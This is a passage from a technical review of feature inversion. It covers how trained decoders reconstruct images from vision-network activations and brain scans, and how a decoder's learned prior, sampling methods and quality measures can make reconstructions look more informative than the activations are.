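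The decoder needed only about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi reported 6 seconds. For someone who wants thousands of reconstructions from one layer, the time saved soon makes up for the time spent training the decoder.

### The coloured apple

To see how AlexNet's category scores preserve colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple and made green and blue versions. AlexNet classed the red apple as a pomegranate with 93% confidence, the green one as a Granny Smith with 99% and the blue one as a croquet ball with 96%. The decoder recovered the right colour from the scores each time.

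Granny Smith apples are green, so the decoder could get the colour from the winning category alone. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the decoder twice more on each set of scores, once keeping only the five largest and setting the rest to zero, and once setting only the five largest to zero. The five largest mattered little. Most of the information about the image was in the other 995 scores, which encode small differences in how much the picture resembles other categories, such as a tennis ball or a lampshade. They link this to "dark knowledge", Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues' idea that the small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain more information than the answer itself.

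The comparison is somewhat uneven, because removing five scores barely changes the list, while removing 995 produces a list unlike any the decoder was trained on. A picture made from only the five largest scores could therefore be poor because the decoder wasn't trained on such lists. A fairer test would train a new decoder on those five scores alone. The success without them is still convincing, because unfamiliar input would only have made reconstruction harder.

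Dosovitskiy and Brox made similar changes to other layers. In the two layers with 4,096 units, they replaced every nonzero value with the same constant, so that only the pattern of active and inactive units remained. This hardly changed the reconstructions, while setting a random half of the values to zero degraded them more. The reconstructions from these layers therefore depend much more on which units are active than on how active they are.

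They also blended the activations of two photographs. When they blended CONV5 activations, the decoder produced one photograph laid over the other, like an average of their pixels. When they blended FC6 activations, the first image gradually changed shape into the second.

### Comparing modern encoders

AlexNet is obsolete, and most current image encoders are transformers, which represent a picture as a grid of tokens, one for each patch. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov and colleagues applied the same method to these encoders. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, in which every token can draw on every other token, followed by layers that enlarge the grid to full image size. They trained it to minimise squared error on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept 4,000 more for validation. Before decoding, they rescaled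 each token's vector to length one, which suppresses extreme values but also discards any information the length encoded.

Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2. Both have the same architecture and about 93 million weights, and both were trained to match pictures with captions. SigLIP 2 was also trained on other tasks, including writing captions and predicting hidden parts of an image. To score a reconstruction, they fed it and the original photograph to a separate encoder and measured the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which is 1 when the outputs point in the same direction.

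SigLIP 2 scored higher than SigLIP at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels across. This was true both when a version of SigLIP 2 computed the scores, which could have biased them towards images made from SigLIP 2's own activations, and when CLIP did. The p-values were all below 0.001, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 1,000 test images even a small advantage can produce p-values that low. The extra training tasks are the most natural explanation for the difference, but SigLIP 2 was also trained on captions in many languages, while SigLIP was trained only on English ones.

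Allakhverdov and colleagues also ranked a wider set of encoders. Those that took larger images did better, such as InternViT at 448 pixels, SigLIP 2 at 512 and SAM, a network that outlines objects, at 1,024. So did those trained mainly on image tasks rather than captions. These causes are hard to separate. SAM produces a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 768 numbers in each, about 3.1 million in total, while a typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels has only about 920,000 colour values. An encoder with an output that large can keep a picture nearly intact without having learned anything special about it. The comparison between the two SigLIP models is much better evidence about training, because their activations are the same size.

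### Swapping red and blue inside the activation

A decoder can also show what happens when someone edits an activation directly. Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for an edit that would exchange red and blue in the picture. They took 1,024 photographs, made a copy of each with red and blue swapped, and encoded both versions with SigLIP 2. Then they searched for a single matrix Q that turns the numbers in each cell of the original's grid into those for the swapped copy, as closely as possible:

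f* ≈ Qf

They required Q to be orthogonal, which means it preserves all lengths and angles. They also required QQ to be the identity, because swapping red and blue twice restores the picture.

A matrix like this leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the others. For example, if an activation were the three colour values (r, g, b), swapping r and b would leave g and r + b unchanged but turn r − b into its negative. SigLIP 2 has 768 numbers per cell instead of three, and Allakhverdov and colleagues did not know in advance which directions would reverse. A matrix fitted without their requirements still mostly preserved or reversed directions, so the pattern wasn't simply a result of those requirements.

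They then applied Q to the activations of new photographs and decoded the results. The pictures were nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours they had swapped in the ordinary way. They had trained the decoder and fitted Q separately, so the two could not have adapted to each other. This is good evidence that SigLIP 2 encodes colour simply and consistently across images. A later version of the work, *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, adds a check with models that can describe pictures, which confirmed that the edit changed the objects' colours.

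### Activations the decoder never saw

Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that a decoder trained on a limited set of photographs may handle some regions of activation space badly. If an edit moves an activation into such a region, the picture may be implausible even though nothing is wrong with the edit. The colour swap was less at risk because it produces an activation close to that of a real photograph with its colours swapped. Many other edits produce activations that no image would produce.

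Measurements in *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) indicate how large the effect can be. They use PSNR, where higher is better and each additional 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold reduction in squared error. At 20 dB, pixels are typically off by about a tenth of the full brightness range. The encoder was a frozen DINOv3, which learned from images without captions. A decoder trained on a combination of 23 of its layers reached 27.0 dB on that combination but only 14.3 dB given layer 11 alone. Another decoder, trained on many combinations of layers, reached 25.1 dB from layer 11.

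So layer 11 contained enough information for a good picture, and the first decoder's squared error was about twelve times as large only because it had never been trained on that kind of input. Anyone who had only that decoder might have concluded that layer 11 discards most of the image.

Unfamiliar activations don't always cause such a collapse. When Rathjens and colleagues gave their decoders activations from neighbouring layers not used in training, the quality fell gradually with distance, mostly through colour shifts in DETR, probably because transformer layers change their activations only a little at a time. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) added noise to the activations while training the decoder, so that it would also work on activations slightly different from those of real photographs.

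### A green stop sign that comes back red

Rathjens and colleagues also used decoders to compare how networks treat colour. They recoloured single objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from successive stages of DETR and ViT. The new colours remained at every stage of ViT but faded in DETR. In reconstructions from DETR's late stages, a stop sign recoloured green appeared red again, and a giraffe recoloured grey appeared yellow. They therefore predicted that DETR would cope better with unusual colours. When they recoloured whole photographs, ViT's accuracy fell but DETR's did not.

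They describe DETR as moving towards prototypical representations, in which a stop sign becomes a typical stop sign. However, the red in a reconstructed stop sign could come entirely from the decoder's training, without DETR encoding any typical colour. If DETR discards the sign's colour, the expected pre-image (the average of all the photographs that fit the activation) will still show a red sign, because nearly all stop signs are red. The accuracy test fits either explanation, since both imply that DETR's late stages largely ignore the actual colour.

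DETR's drift towards typical colours and shapes seems to come mostly from its architecture. DETR first passes the image through a convolutional network, ResNet-50, while ViT sends the patches almost directly to its transformer. Retraining DETR as a classifier did not remove the drift, so the task was probably not responsible. When Rathjens and colleagues removed the later blocks of ResNet-50, the reconstructions became steadily more faithful.

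Their decoders differ from Dosovitskiy and Brox's in one important respect. They trained a separate small decoder for each stage of the encoder, which rebuilds the previous stage's activation, and then chained the decoders together back to the pixels. For comparison they also trained ordinary decoders that go straight from a late stage to the image. The results for the last stage of Swin, another transformer classifier, show how much this choice matters:

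| Decoder for Swin's last stage | Squared error per pixel | Reconstructions that Swin classed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the image | 0.018 | 17% |
| Chain of small decoders | 0.029 | 46% |

The direct decoder has the lower error because it fills in what it can't determine with grey averages, as the derivation predicts. Decoders in the chain also average, but over activations, and the next decoder turns the result into something more definite. The chain's pictures are therefore easier to recognise but further from the original photographs. For encoders that keep most of the detail, such as ViT, the chain's pictures were no easier to recognise. Someone auditing a model with only one kind of decoder could therefore misjudge how much a late layer preserves.

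### Sharper pictures from frozen encoders

Since 2025, developers of image generators have worked hard on decoders for frozen encoders, because they want generators that produce activations and need decoders to turn these into pictures. Zheng and colleagues decoded DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden patches. By their measure, all three gave better reconstructions than the purpose-built autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Many researchers had assumed that encoders trained to recognise content would lose too much detail to do this.

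Instead of squared error, their training objective adds up the absolute pixel error, a "perceptual" error that compares a separate trained network's responses to the original and the reconstruction, and an adversarial term that favours outputs another network classifies as real photographs. In the two-pixel world, absolute error alone would not favour any value between 0 and 1 for a pixel, since they all give the same average error of 0.5. The adversarial term would then penalise (0.5, 0.5), because no real image looks like that. This makes the pictures sharper, but blur no longer shows which details the activation leaves undetermined, and a crisp patch of fur may come from the decoder rather than the activation.

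Their measure of quality, rFID, compares the overall statistics of all the reconstructions with those of all the originals, so a decoder can score well with realistic details that are wrong for the particular photograph. When the DINOv3 decoders were tested on the full combination of layers, the one trained on many combinations had the better PSNR, 27.5 against 27.0 dB, but the worse rFID, 0.42 against 0.18 (lower is better).

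The pixel-by-pixel measures are more useful for studying what an activation contains, and they show that it can lack visual detail. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DINO-Tok* that reconstructions from the last layer of a DINO encoder had shifted colours and lacked fine texture. Adding information from an early layer corrected the colours and restored the texture. They conclude that DINO's training suppresses details of appearance in the last layer.

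A weak decoder could produce the same symptoms, but other results mostly support Jia and colleagues. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) compares several decoders on 50 street photographs. Two decoders for the same DINOv2 activation reached 18.2 and 20.1 dB, and one for the last layer of a small DINOv3 reached 19.5 dB. The same decoder design reached 26.8 dB when it received the sum of 23 layers from a larger DINOv3. The larger encoder may account for part of that gain, but the choice of layers probably accounts for more. Training the decoder on more general photographs than ImageNet's had a smaller but still considerable effect, raising the result to 29.1 dB.

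The activation can also contain more than the grid that most decoders receive. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have versions with register tokens, a few extra lists of numbers that belong to no particular patch of the image. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reports that decoders rebuilt images better when they received four registers as well as the patches, including images from collections outside the decoders' training data. The registers evidently hold some information about the scene as a whole, and if a decoder received only the patches, the encoder would seem to have lost that information.

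## What do generative decoders add?

An averaging decoder returns one blurred picture for each activation. A generative decoder randomly picks one of the sharp images that could have produced the activation, so each run gives a different picture. Comparing several of these pictures shows which properties of the image the activation determines and which can vary, but only if the decoder has learned how natural images that share an activation differ.

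### From the average to a sample

For an activation a, let p(x | a) be the distribution of natural images that produce it, weighted by how often each image occurs. A decoder trained on squared error approximates the mean of this distribution, whereas a generative decoder is trained to sample from it. In the two-pixel world, a generative decoder should turn an activation of 1 into (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, and never into the grey (0.5, 0.5).

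This makes its pictures less accurate on average. In this example, a sample has an average squared error of 1, twice that of the grey picture. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that this doubling is general. Let m be the mean of p(x | a), x the original image and x′ a sample. Once a is known, x and x′ are independent, so the cross term averages to zero:

average of ‖x − x′‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + average of ‖x′ − m‖²

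If x′ has the same distribution as x, the two terms on the right are equal, and the error is exactly twice the lowest possible. This lowers PSNR, the decibel scale for pixel accuracy, by about 3 dB.

Blau and Michaeli show that, for any measure of distance from the original, there is a limit beyond which reconstructions can get closer to their originals only by becoming, as a group, less like natural images. A better measure of similarity therefore wouldn't remove the conflict between accuracy and realism.

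### What stays constant and what varies

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) explain in *Making Sense of CNNs* how to interpret a set of samples. The activation encodes whatever stays constant across them and does not specify whatever varies. In the two-pixel world, the total brightness stays at 1 while the position of the lit pixel changes. The samples also show that exactly one pixel is lit each time, which the grey average does not show.

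However, a property that stays constant across samples is evidence about the activation only if it varies among natural images. Every natural image in the two-pixel world has exactly one lit pixel, so this property would stay constant even if the decoder received no activation. Similarly, every sampled face will have its nose above its mouth.

The rule also assumes that the decoder has learned the true p(x | a). A decoder that always returned (1, 0) would make it seem that the activation records which pixel is lit. Conversely, with the encoder x₁ + 2x₂, the activation does identify the image, but a decoder that ignored its input and returned one of the two images at random would make the position seem lost.

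Both errors are hard to detect because a dataset normally contains only one true image for each activation. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for scientific measurements such as MRI scans, and reports that the main kinds of generative model all tend to produce too little variety. In feature inversion, that would make activations look more informative than they are.

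Variation can also come from the decoder. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, split an image into a part that a linear measurement determines and a part that it can't detect. For the encoder x₁ + x₂, these are the sum of the pixels and their difference. The difference should vary between samples because the activation contains no information about it. If the sum also varies, the decoder has failed to recover it correctly from the activation.

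### Separating an activation from what it leaves out

Jacobsen and colleagues could recombine category scores with the rest of an image because their classifier was exactly invertible. Most networks aren't, so Rombach and colleagues train a separate invertible network for the layer they want to study.

They start with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a photograph x into a short code c and turns the code back into a picture. In most of their experiments the code has 128 numbers. The invertible network t then takes the code, together with the activation a, and produces a list v of the same length:

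v = t(c; a) and c = t⁻¹(v; a)

Training adjusts t until v looks like random numbers from a standard normal distribution whatever the activation is. At that point v holds only the information that a lacks. The loss for each photograph, leaving out a constant, is

½‖t(c; a)‖² − log |det J|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of t with respect to c. The first term pulls every v towards zero. The second penalises t for squeezing different codes together, so the values of v stay spread out. To sample an image, Rombach and colleagues draw v at random, compute c = t⁻¹(v; a), and decode c into a picture. In the two-pixel world, negative values of v might give (1, 0) and positive ones (0, 1).

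Sampling helps most when the activation leaves much of the image undetermined. Rombach and colleagues sampled images from AlexNet activations and compared them with those of a decoder that returns a single image. They used FID, a measure of overall realism closely related to rFID (lower is better). At the last convolutional layer, sampling scored 23.6 and the single-image decoder scored 25.2. At the final category probabilities, the scores were 27.4 and 352.6, respectively.

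One of their experiments comes close to testing the reading rule against a known answer. They trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, to name handwritten digits whose colours and backgrounds were random. This task requires information about the digit but not the colours. After 4,000 training steps, samples from a single activation showed many different digits. After 36,000 steps, they nearly always showed the right one. By then, the share of the variation in digits that the activation explained had risen from about 3% to 36%, while the share of the variation in background colour that it explained had fallen from 38% to 3%. Before any training, the activation contained mostly information about background colour, so that information was present without being learned.

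Rombach and colleagues also studied FaceNet, a face recognition network, by generating 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, as it should for a network that identifies people, but glasses stayed visible in samples from every layer. To test whether FaceNet relies on glasses, they edited single attributes of the faces and measured how much the network's final output changed. The output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses, which suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognise someone who has just put glasses on. The edits are stronger evidence of this reliance than the samples because they show an effect on the output.

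The autoencoder limits the method because a detail it can't represent in 128 numbers will not appear correctly in any sample, even if the activation encodes that detail.

### Diffusion decoders and self-supervised networks

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) avoid the short code by using a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to a photograph. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Bordes and colleagues reduce the activation to 512 numbers, which set the scale and offset of the values in each block of the diffusion model, so every denoising step depends on the activation. The training set has only one photograph for nearly every activation, so the model has to use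 photographs with similar activations to learn what can vary.

They used this decoder on self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. A typical one receives two altered versions of the same photograph, perhaps cropped and recoloured differently, and learns to give them similar outputs. During training, it consists of a large backbone, here a ResNet-50 that outputs 2,048 numbers, and a small projector on top. The training objective applies only to the projector's output, but users normally discard the projector and keep the backbone. Many researchers believed the backbone had become invariant to the alterations.

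Pictures generated from a backbone activation all looked much like the original, including the animal's pose and size, while those from the projector varied a great deal. Bordes and colleagues then altered a photograph and checked whether the samples changed with it. For the backbones of DINO and SimCLR, two self-supervised networks, the samples changed with the object's size, the background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour or greyscale, but not with vertical shifts. The projector seemed to keep the object's size but lose the background colours and the difference between colour and greyscale.

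So most of the invariance seems to arise in the projector, which would explain why simple classifiers using the backbone's outputs were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than those using the projector's. Barlow Twins, another self-supervised network, is an exception. Its projector is much larger, with 8,192 outputs, and samples from it differed little from the backbone's, except that they were less tied to colour.

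The decoder also helped Bordes and colleagues to diagnose a failure. They had trained one network using only crops, without recolouring, and a classifier built on it was 95% accurate on the training photographs but only about 20% accurate on new ones. The decoder's samples from this network's activations had the right colours and textures but the wrong shapes. The network could match two crops of the same photograph by colour alone, so it had apparently learned little else.

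To check that the samples fitted the activations, Bordes and colleagues ran them back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were to each sample's. A rank of 1 means the original photograph was the closest. The average rank was 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins and 1.16 for SimCLR, but 5.65 for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. They think this is because training with labels gives photographs of the same category similar activations, so a small error changes which one is closest. A rank of 5.65 out of 50,000 is still very close, but some of the extra variety in the labelled network's samples could come from the decoder.

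In another case the decoder was clearly the problem. A decoder trained on ImageNet photographs produced poor reconstructions from DINO's activations for street scenes in which flat colours mark the objects. When Bordes and colleagues trained a second decoder on such images and left DINO unchanged, the new decoder rebuilt them almost perfectly, which showed that the activations already contained the information.

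### Borrowing a pretrained generator

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) start with a diffusion model that already generates realistic images from text. They keep its weights fixed and add a ControlNet, which is a trainable copy of some of the model's blocks. The ControlNet receives the activation and adds its outputs to those of the original blocks. These additions are zero at first, so training begins with a working generator. The text prompt is always the same and only asks for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. Their stated aim is to match the activation rather than recover the original photograph.

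Bordes and colleagues decode an activation after the network has averaged it over all positions, a step called pooling. FeatInv uses the grid from just before this step, which for a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. Neukirch and colleagues trained decoders for both the full grid and the pooled activation. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, the original photograph's top category was among the generated picture's top five for 94% of pictures decoded from the full grid, but for only 42% of those decoded from the pooled activation.

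They conclude that pooled activations are too coarse for studying a model's structure, but the result seems to reflect the decoder more than the activations. The rest of the classifier receives only the pooled activation, so any picture that reproduced it would get the same category scores. A correct decoder would therefore score close to 100% with either version, apart from small resizing errors. The pooled decoder evidently failed to use much of the information it received, so the variety in its pictures is a poor guide to what pooling discards. The close matches that Bordes and colleagues obtained from pooled activations support this explanation.

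Other classifiers also recognised the pictures generated from the full grid. When FeatInv used ConvNeXt's activations, a SwinV2 transformer ranked the expected category in its top five for 95% of the pictures. The pictures therefore don't depend on quirks of ConvNeXt, as an optimised image might.

Sampling also makes it easier to see the effect of an edit. Neukirch and colleagues weakened one concept in an activation to a quarter of its strength and decoded the original and edited versions from the same random noise, so any difference between the two pictures came from the edit. They repeated this with five noise patterns and mapped the typical change at each pixel. For photographs of a small blue bird, three concepts corresponded to the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves.

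However, FeatInv relies on a setting called guidance, which can distort the variety of the samples. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, as n₁ with the prompt and as n₀ without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

n = n₀ + w(n₁ − n₀)

With w = 1 there is no exaggeration. Neukirch and colleagues chose w = 1.75 for the full grid and w = 8 for pooled activations because these values gave the best FID. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, which introduced the technique in 2022, acknowledges that it improves quality but reduces diversity. Suppose that two images are equally common and a prompt makes one of them three times as likely as the other. One would usually expect w = 2 to make it nine times as likely. Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, show that guidance generally doesn't sample from even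 this sharpened distribution. If a property stays constant across guided samples, the guidance may therefore be the reason.

### Predicting the centre and the spread first

A diffusion decoder normally starts from noise that has nothing to do with the activation. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, start from a rough guess instead. They work with the codes of a pretrained autoencoder, which are grids laid out like the image. One network predicts μ, the average code of all images with the given activation. Another predicts the covariance Σ, which describes how far the codes spread around that average and which values vary together. A starting point is then

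z₀ = μ + Lε, where LLᵀ = Σ

and ε is random noise. L links only values at nearby positions, because a full matrix would be far too large.

A method called flow matching then moves z₀ to a finished code. During training, Perera and colleagues draw a straight line from a starting point z₀ to the code z₁ of the real photograph, with points

zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁

A third network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from the current point, the time t and the activation. Many lines from a z₀ to a z₁ can pass through the same point, so the network learns their average direction. To generate an image, the decoder follows the predicted directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

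In the two-pixel world, the predicted centre for an activation of 1 would be the grey (0.5, 0.5). Each pixel has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is −0.25 because one is dark whenever the other is lit. Every starting point therefore has the form (0.5 + s, 0.5 − s), so its two pixels already add up to 1. The flow takes the points with positive s to (1, 0) and those with negative s to (0, 1). Without the covariance, many starting points would have two bright or two dark pixels, and the flow would have to correct them.

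The network that predicts directions must also take the activation as input. Otherwise the method guarantees only that the outputs as a whole look like natural images, not that each output fits its own activation. Perera and colleagues want to recover usable pictures when a device sends a server its activations instead of its photographs, but the predicted spread is also useful for interpretation. Before the decoder generates anything, the spread shows where the activation leaves the image uncertain.

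### Why the quality measures disagree

Perera and colleagues retrained several earlier decoders under the same conditions and compared them on five networks. Four of their measures are especially useful here:

- PSNR, the measure of pixel accuracy, can confirm that colours and edges are in the right places, but it favours blur and penalises a sharp picture that fits the activation equally well.
- LPIPS compares a separate network's responses to the picture and the original, and roughly follows human judgements of similarity (lower is better). It can confirm that two pictures look alike, but it also penalises a valid alternative to the original.
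- The re-encoding distance runs the picture through the network under study and compares the result with the target activation (lower is better). It can confirm that the picture is close to being a pre-image, but not that it looks natural or that the samples vary enough.
- MUSIQ predicts how highly people would rate a picture, without reference to the original (higher is better). A good photograph of something else entirely would also score well.

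For ConvNeXt, FeatInv had the best MUSIQ score, 71.9 against 68.3 for the new method. However, its LPIPS was about twice as high, so its pictures were attractive but much less like the originals. The prompt asked for a high-quality, professional image, which may partly explain this. The table also includes FIA-Flow, an earlier decoder that returns a single image, and two variants of the new method with different starting points.

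| Decoder for ConvNeXt | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Re-encoding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatInv | 15.17 | 0.346 | 0.073 |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.86 | 0.201 | 0.054 |
| Perera and colleagues, full method | 20.78 | 0.171 | 0.052 |
| The same, starting from the mean alone | 21.24 | 0.262 | 0.085 |
| The same, starting from plain noise | 19.80 | 0.197 | 0.060 |

Starting from the mean alone gave the highest PSNR of any starting point but much worse values on the other two measures. Blau and Michaeli describe this conflict and recommend always reporting one measure that uses the original and one that doesn't.

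Only the re-encoding distance, of the four measures, involves the network under study, so it matters most for interpretation. But it can also disagree with the others. For Swin, FIA-Flow's pictures were closer to the target activation than the new method's (0.567 against 0.591), but they looked less like the originals. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) reports pictures whose activations were very close to the target even though some contained black regions that didn't belong.

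None of these measures tests whether the samples vary by the right amount, but the doubling rule allows a rough check. The best PSNR on ConvNeXt was about 21.9 dB, and the best possible averaging decoder would do at least that well. True samples should score 3 dB below that optimum, so at least about 18.9 dB. FeatInv reaches only 15.2 dB, so its pictures differ from the originals by more than the missing information can explain. The samples of Perera and colleagues reach 20.8 dB, which means they vary too little unless some averaging decoder could reach about 23.8 dB, well above any in the comparison.

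A coverage test examines the spread more directly. In the version that Remy and colleagues build on, the tester picks a reference image and calculates the fraction of samples closer to it than the true photograph is. If the decoder is correct, this fraction will be below 10% for a tenth of the photographs, below 50% for half, and so on. A decoder that always returns (1, 0) would fail, although its re-encoding distance is perfect. But a decoder that ignores the activation and returns random natural images can pass when the tester pools the results over all activations. Remy and colleagues therefore let the reference image depend on the measurement and assess many choices separately. The re-encoding distance would also expose the decoder that returns random images, so using both tests makes sense.

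## How much of the picture comes from the decoder?

A decoder learns what images look like as well as how to reconstruct them from activations, so its pictures can contain details that the activations didn't encode. These details are hard to detect because researchers usually don't know what an activation encodes. The clearest cases are those where researchers know that something is missing from the decoder's input.

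### Colour from greyscale descriptors

Before trained networks became common, programmers designed image descriptors by hand. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders for three of them. HOG divides a picture into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and records how strong the edges in each cell are in each direction. SIFT finds distinctive points, about 3,000 in one of their photographs, and describes the edges around each. Local binary patterns (LBP) compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox converted every photograph to greyscale before computing the descriptors, but trained the decoders to reproduce the colour original.

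The decoders produced colour pictures in which sky, sea, grass and trees usually had the right colours. Some people came out grey, and now and then an object had a definite but wrong colour. Two photographs that look the same in greyscale have identical descriptors, so the decoder must colour them identically. A green lawn in the reconstruction therefore shows that the descriptor distinguishes grass from other things and that grass in the training photographs was mostly green, but not that this lawn was green.

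The three decoders also tended to produce the same colours. This agreement does not confirm the colours, because all three decoders had learned from the same photographs and so shared a prior.

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the decoders with the same pixel error they used for AlexNet. The errors were 0.24 for HOG, 0.28 for SIFT and 0.38 for LBP. Two earlier methods of inverting HOG, one of them Mahendran and Vedaldi's, had errors of 0.61 and 0.63. As with AlexNet, this measure favours the decoders. Guessing a colour correctly lowers the error just as reading an edge correctly does, so a low error doesn't show how much of the picture came from the descriptor.

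The source of the brightness is less clear. HOG rescales its edge strengths, so a dim photograph and a bright one should give nearly the same numbers, yet the reconstructions were dark and light in the right places. The rescaling includes a small constant, which might preserve a trace of the original brightness. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by multiplying the input image by 10 or by 0.1. The reconstructions hardly changed, so the decoder wasn't relying on that trace. They suggest that the decoder uses the content of the scene and also adds up edges across the picture, since a series of dark-to-light edges implies that one side is lighter. Adding up edges would recover information from the descriptor, while using the content would draw on the prior, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

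A decoder can produce a plausible picture even when there is no original. Dosovitskiy and Brox made up AlexNet activations by drawing each unit's value at random from the values it took across 4,096 photographs. The pictures decoded from the last convolutional layer looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers were much more realistic.

### Pictures from brain activity

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in attempts to reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels, and the visual areas contain about 14,000. The brain is the encoder, and the voxel values take the place of the activation. In most pipelines, a translator, often a linear regression, turns the voxel values into the features that an AI model would compute for the same image. A generator then turns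 those features into a picture.

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested three such pipelines. StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser use diffusion models guided by features that CLIP computes from captions. The older iCNN translates brain activity into VGG19 activations, then searches for an image that matches them. Two of the researchers helped develop iCNN, so they weren't neutral.

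All three pipelines worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which people viewed thousands of COCO photographs. Deeprecon is a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. On Deeprecon, the two diffusion pipelines still produced realistic pictures, but of the wrong things, and even turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes, while iCNN's pictures remained faithful.

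NSD seems to have made reconstruction easier than it looked. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of its photographs, they found only about 40 clusters, which they could label with single words such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs overlapped considerably, often in layout as well as subject. A pipeline could therefore do well by identifying a photograph's cluster and using the generator to produce a typical image of that kind.

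Deeprecon also has much less brain data, which might explain some of the failure. A second test avoids this difference by using NSD alone. Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training set to find out whether the translator could predict subject matter it hadn't been trained on. To decode responses to skiing photographs, for instance, they trained the translator without any. For comparison, they trained another on equally few samples but kept some skiing photographs. Without the cluster, the share of translated features that matched the correct cluster was often 0%, and for every cluster it was much lower than with the equal-sized training set.

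Linear regression explains much of this. If y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training images, the prediction for a new brain response is always

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where only the weights m depend on the new response. Suppose that every training image in the two-pixel world has a dark right pixel, as in (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), and that the features are simply the pixels. Any weighted sum of these images also has a dark right pixel. The translator can't output (0, 1), however clearly the brain response indicates it. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, more varied training data cured it, and the number of clusters needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

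### Random brain data and the best of five

The original study of StableDiffusionReconstruction generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values separately across the test images, which left the brain data with no information about the images. Picking the best of five still gave convincing examples. The Brain-Diffuser study didn't select its pictures in this way.

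In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much brain data such pipelines need. They found the lowest score by replacing the voxels with random noise, and the highest by giving the generator the image's true features. For Brain-Diffuser, similarity to the original in CLIP's feature space ranged only from 0.48 to 0.88, so a pipeline that ignored the brain data would still get more than half the highest score.

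They then reduced the roughly 14,000 voxel values to 50 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the voxels. Brain-Diffuser kept 95% of its original CLIP similarity, 89% of its pixel correlation and 75% of its score on DreamSim, a measure of perceptual similarity. These percentages overstate how much performance it kept, because the scores' baselines are above zero. Still, the results show that the pictures can look detailed when little brain data reaches the generator. They don't show that the brain data contained only 50 numbers' worth of information, since a better pipeline might use more.

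### How much evidence is a realistic picture?

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio. Let T mean that a picture really carries information from the activation or brain response, and C that the picture passes some test, such as looking realistic. Then

odds of T after the test = odds of T before × Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

Suppose a picture looks realistic 95% of the time when it carries the information and 90% of the time when it doesn't, because the generator nearly always produces something realistic. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing a realistic picture should raise someone's confidence that it carries the information from 50% to about 51%.

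Now suppose the test is to pick the original from 100 candidates using the picture alone. The pick might be correct 90% of the time if the picture contains the information, and 1% of the time if it doesn't. A correct pick then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90, which raises the same person's confidence from 50% to about 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of test matters more than the quality of the picture.

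Counting only the best of several attempts weakens even a good test. If a decoder with no information has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The ratio of a genuine decoder's success probability to this one can't exceed about 20, even if the genuine decoder always succeeds.

The candidates also matter. Many studies use only two: the original and one other test image. Suppose that the test images fall equally into k categories and that the decoder recovers the category but nothing else. It chooses correctly with probability q when the two images come from different categories, and has to guess when they come from the same one. Shirakawa and colleagues show that its accuracy is

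(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

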